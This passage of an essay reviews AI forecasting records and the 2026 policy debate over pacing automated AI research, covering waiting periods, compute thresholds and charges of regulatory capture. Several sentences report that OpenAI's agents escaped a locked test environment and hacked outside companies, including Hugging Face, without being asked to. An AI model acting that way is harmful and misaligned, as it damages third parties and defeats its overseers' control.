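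The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five were solved. Four earlier models had each solved one.

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which collected answers in August and September 2025, the median expert gave 60% by 2040, a quarter gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave at least 81%. AI did so about a year later. That doesn't refute a forecast of 60%, but if the chance was the same every year, the forecast implies about 6% for the first year. Experts who expected the odds to rise as AI improved would have given that year even less.

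These misses are correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because it was unclear whether the faster progress would last. Any panellist who did the same would have been too low on many questions at once. The same models also produced METR's time horizons and the mathematical proofs, so the panel's errors add little new evidence for the threshold view. They also do not count directly against Narayanan and Kapoor, who agreed in November 2025 that AI might match experts on every major benchmark by 2027 or 2028.

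Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment, the part of the record most relevant to the tool view. According to Todd, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. This understates the error of Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

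Superforecasters have a longer history of underestimating AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in an earlier tournament they gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later occurred, while specialists gave 24.6%. By itself, this comparison favours anyone who predicts a lot of progress, because it leaves out the advances that did not occur.

### How *AI 2027* graded itself

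*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that overall progress in 2025 was 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At that pace, a measure takes 20 months to reach the level the scenario predicted after 13. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

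The overall pace rises to 75% if every prediction is counted equally instead of being averaged within categories first. The authors revised their own figure to about 75% in July and to 70–90% by August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the scenario's section on mid-2026 more of a miss, because China had not carried out the predicted merger of its AI projects into one national effort.

The average also hides a shortfall in the measure that matters most to the scenario, AI's speedup of research. The blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the authors' own estimate, this speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centres kept the average up. The authors explain that they had overestimated the speedup in early 2025, when the scenario begins.

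By November, they considered the same quantity five months ahead of the scenario. A real acceleration could explain part of this reversal, but the February figure was largely their own judgement, while the November one comes from METR's heavily redacted study. The estimate moved from far behind schedule to well ahead of it in nine months, which shows that nobody yet measures this quantity well, even though the whole forecast depends on it.

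### The scenario that nobody could reject

LEAP's most criticised question offered three scenarios for 2030, much like those in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slowest scenario, in which robots can already load dishwashers in some homes, was ambitious. Anyone who expected stagnation had no scenario that matched their view, and might have raised their idea of normal progress to fit the list.

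Connacher Murphy, a LEAP author, replied that panellists had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. LEAP has many other kinds of question, and he did not want readers to rely on this one for extreme outcomes. His reply shows that a sceptic could answer the question, but the wording may still have affected the answers. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the Institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in odds alongside examples such as lightning strikes.

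Bouchard's other objection led to a correction. The Institute had reported that experts saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but it had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. An expert could answer 23% because they were sure that 23% of the panel would choose it, or because they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody would. The Institute changed its report and its announcement to say that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. LEAP's AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

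Later waves ask experts to forecast outcomes assuming similar scenarios, so the forecasts depend on how the scenarios are worded but not on the disputed 23%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. They expect people to be about equally satisfied with their lives in both scenarios.

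### Good forecasters and events without precedent

Forecasting works well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Events generally happened about as often as forecasters predicted, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best people at such questions. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, adds that researchers still have to learn how this skill declines on less conventional questions, such as what would happen if some other event occurred.

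Forecasters can improve at predicting elections with practice because there are many elections, but an intelligence explosion would happen at most once. Until it does, forecasters who give it a lower probability will score better. Suppose an unprecedented event has a 10% chance of happening each year. There is a 59% chance that it doesn't happen within five years, in which case a forecaster who said 1% every year will have a better score than one who correctly said 10%. Superforecasters' records therefore support their low estimates of extreme change less than they support their estimates of next year's inflation.

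The modellers' record has a similar gap. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo expects politics and the economy to increasingly determine what happens with AI. Predicting how fast coding benchmarks rise also doesn't test whether automated research accelerates itself, because that stage of *AI 2027* is still in the future.

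The November forecast at least has a close deadline, the end of 2027. If no company by then would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the modellers will have been wrong about the claim that sets them apart from the panel.

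## Slowing research or strengthening defences in the policy dispute of 2026

Forecasters can wait until the end of 2027 to see whether a company has automated its research, but a government that wants to influence the outcome has to act sooner. During 2026, people on each side turned their view into a political programme.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience by strengthening whatever AI might damage, such as hospital computer systems, and to regulate particular uses. They also want public bodies to adopt AI, partly because defenders need it too. They distrust limits on who may build advanced AI, because such limits leave the technology with a few companies and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards.

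People who hold the threshold view want governments to intervene in AI development through tests before release, a power to block dangerous models and the ability to slow research. They value defences too, but doubt that hospitals could patch their systems fast enough if AI became much better at hacking every week.

Both camps base arguments on how slowly institutions move. Narayanan and Kapoor see this slowness as a reason to expect gradual effects from AI. It worries Amodei, who in *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmakers to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

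### The letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

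The letter's signatories ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes the tools as a precaution in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. OpenAI's endorsement was just as conditional. The company said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

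The signatories gave little argument for their request, so IFP reconstructed one from three claims and assessed each. The first claim is that companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP found empirical support for this, including a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. But IFP added that full automation might only keep progress at its present pace.

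The second claim is that automated research would be dangerous. Attackers might gain new abilities before defenders could respond, companies might lose control of their models, and a company that kept its best models to itself might gain great power over everyone else. IFP thinks these risks are plausible if progress accelerates, but hard to evaluate with existing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would also concentrate power.

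The third claim is that the option to pace research is a good response. IFP found the word "pacing" too vague to judge and proposed a conditional version. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company did such research, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers into safety work, defences or wider use of existing AI. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

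A sceptic who thinks no company will reach the line has little reason to object to where this rule draws it. It is hard, however, to know when a company has reached it. IFP wants companies to publish measurements of how far they have automated their research, but does not want the law to require it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June, would partly solve this problem by requiring companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up AI research.

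### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He had since become convinced that companies must slow down, because AI was accelerating its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

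On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

His most original proposal is a waiting period. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Research would continue with the previous model. If each new model made research 20% faster than the one before, and the wait kept researchers one model behind, they would work at 83% of the speed they could have reached. If each new model doubled the speed of research, they would work at 50%. The rule would therefore slow research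 only slightly if AI adds little to it, as many who hold the tool view expect, and would slow it more as the feedback loop gets stronger.

A waiting period might not delay AI progress much, however. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their similar result is not independent confirmation. Their estimate of 126 days is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hoped for a year or two.

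Lifland also assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The company now says that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, after saying in September that it did not. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the postponement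 delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Both can be right, since a delay can greatly affect a company's competitive position while barely changing when someone develops those capabilities.

Some people who hold the threshold view think Amodei's plan is far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

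Amodei objects to stopping because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland's group answers that the United States should pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. The group thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If that is right, a slowdown by the United States alone would be too short. But a long pause is also unlikely to work if China won't agree to it or nobody can verify China's compliance.

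### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping regulation to serve themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses that adapt many small models for their own purposes can't.

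The arithmetic supports him. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that made $50 million. Exempting small companies would remove most of this objection, but Sacks doubts that the exemption would last. In October he warned that a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, would count any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as frontier AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

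Small models can be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Lawmakers have to choose between burdening start-ups and granting an exemption that leaves some of these models unexamined.

Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one lenient federal law to replace stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it complied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei opposing both. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The plan could still favour large companies, but lawmakers can examine its effect on competition without deciding what Amodei intended.

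### What governments did

The US government had already gained influence over AI model releases without a new law. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on 1 July. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6's initial release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

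Neither camp should be content with that arrangement. Officials can delay a product, but on the threshold view the most dangerous period may come before release, while a company uses the model for research. People who hold the tool view have reason to fear officials using this power without published rules. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the administration would not disclose how the framework worked.

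On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). But two weeks later he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

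In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

The administration has therefore adopted the language of the threshold view while rejecting most of its policies. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms also differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, which would have regulators watch how people use AI. New federal legislation may have to be modest. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes that members of the Congress elected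 in November want strict rules, but that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. He sees this as a chance for lighter regulation.

The British government's language is closer to Amodei's. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on this when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call the same day. Governments can easily agree on the principle because it doesn't specify which research any of them should stop.

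### Turning a threshold into numbers

A company has to know beforehand whether a law covers it, so a law can't apply "when AI becomes dangerous". Legislators instead use quantities that they expect to accompany dangerous abilities, mainly the number of calculations used in training and the developer's revenue.

| Law | What brings a developer under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 calculations in training creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
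| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A large frontier developer | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

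Engineers estimate training calculations with a simple formula:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 calculations, just under the EU's threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The advantage of this measure is that companies can calculate it before training starts, whereas they can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model.

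The measure becomes less accurate with time. If software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Tadepalli estimated, a model that once needed 10^26 calculations would need only 10^25 after two and a half years, and would fall below a limit set at the higher number. Cheaper chips also let more companies cross any fixed limit, as Sacks complains. An outdated limit can therefore both miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. It also does not account for abilities that a model gains after training, for instance by spending longer on each answer.

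Revenue is a good measure of which developers can afford an audit but a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing for sale would fall below a revenue limit even if it had the most capable model in the world. The EU's law provides ways to correct some of these errors. The European Commission can classify a model below the law's threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose one. These provisions make the law more accurate but give officials more discretion.

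The gap is bigger for automated research. Laws in California and New York require safety frameworks that also cover models a company uses only internally, but IFP points out that neither law requires specific disclosures about automated research. IFP also says that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack on other companies' systems. Computing power and revenue are sensible criteria for deciding which companies must submit to tests, but judging whether a company is approaching a threshold would require the test results and evidence of how it uses its models.

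### Who gains from each description

A warning that a product may soon surpass humanity also advertises the product. Quartz interpreted Amodei's January essay on AI's dangers as partly "a positioning statement". Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay. If investors reward a company for slowing down, the company gives up less by delaying than it appears to.

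The tool view also has commercial uses. A company that presents AI as ordinary software can argue that ordinary law is enough, and hospitals and banks are more likely to buy something that sounds familiar. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run models anyone can download, and in July it led an open letter supporting such models. The letter appealed to a long tradition of building on others' work.

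Other critics reject both descriptions. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, objects that the word "normal" makes AI seem inevitable, so that people discuss how to adapt to it and stop considering whether to refuse it. This is a fair objection to the word, but less so to Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. If AI affects the world through people's decisions to adopt it, as they argue, a school can decide not to. Claims that AI is near a threshold can also make it seem inevitable, as when companies say that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. Karpf writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that rules can change what is profitable for companies to build.

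None of these motives shows which view is true. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Anthropic would warn of an approaching threshold if there were one, and a 60% chance that it would do so if there were not, because warnings attract investors and customers. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, enough to raise a reader's confidence that a threshold is near from 50% to 60%. If Anthropic would issue the warning in either case, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should ignore the warning, but it still wouldn't be evidence that there is no danger. The same reasoning applies when a chip company says that AI needs no special rules.

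Motives matter more when deciding who should write and enforce the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Evaluators with access to a company's records could check its claims, as long as the company did not control what they published.

### Whether uncertainty favours precaution

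Someone who thinks a threshold unlikely may still want to prepare for it, as homeowners insure against fires they do not expect. But a small chance of an enormous loss does not justify every precaution. Suppose a rule costs society $10 billion and, if AI progress accelerates sharply, would lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 10% to 8%. The rule would be worth $100 billion on average if that acceleration happened, so it pays for itself only if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. If the rule were half as effective, that chance would have to be above 20%.

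The figures are invented, but they show that the decision depends as much on whether a precaution works as on how likely the threshold is. This calculation requires evidence like Lifland's estimate that a six-week delay in training gains two or three days.

Precautions can also create dangers. Slowing AI development may delay cures, and a country that stops alone may lose its lead. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that it would give the government comprehensive control over AI and advanced computing. The concern about a few companies holding too much power also applies to a government that decides who may run a large computer.

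People who favour precaution reply that governments can lift a temporary limit but nobody can undo a catastrophe. They are right, although temporary powers often outlast the reasons for them. Their argument supports limits that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and early work on anything that takes years to build, such as a way to verify an agreement with China.

IFP adds a reason to prepare that does not depend on believing in a threshold. If AI causes a frightening accident and officials have no plan, the public may demand a crude response, such as a broad ban on new data centres. People who see AI as a useful tool would dislike such a ban even more than a narrow rule written in advance.

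### Measures that make sense on either view

IFP looked for policies that would be worth having even if automated research proved harmless. It wanted them to be cheap or useful for other reasons, to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and to avoid punishing cautious companies. It also wanted them to target only serious, irreversible harm and to avoid creating an agency that someone could easily misuse.

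| Measure | If the tool view is right | If the threshold view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger defences against hacking and disease | Protects against ordinary criminals and epidemics | Limits the damage from a sudden jump in AI's abilities, but may not keep up |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps regulators learn from mistakes | Gives early warning from inside companies |
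| More technical experts in government | Produces better rules for AI's uses | Helps officials recognise an acceleration |
| Research on verifying international agreements | Costs a modest sum and may go unused | Makes a joint slowdown possible |
| A waiting period before AI helps build AI | Slows research slightly | Buys a few months |
| A general pause | Delays benefits for little gain | Could buy years, if other countries join |

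The first three are close to what the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor had already agreed on in their joint statement. They are also cheap by the industry's standards. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI. Anthropic took in that much every 11 hours in the third quarter. Companies can also do some of the work themselves. Amodei reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

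The waiting period is harder to judge, because it meets IFP's condition about cautious companies only if the law binds every leading developer. As long as only Anthropic waits 14 days, a rival with an equally good model can use it for research on the day training ends.
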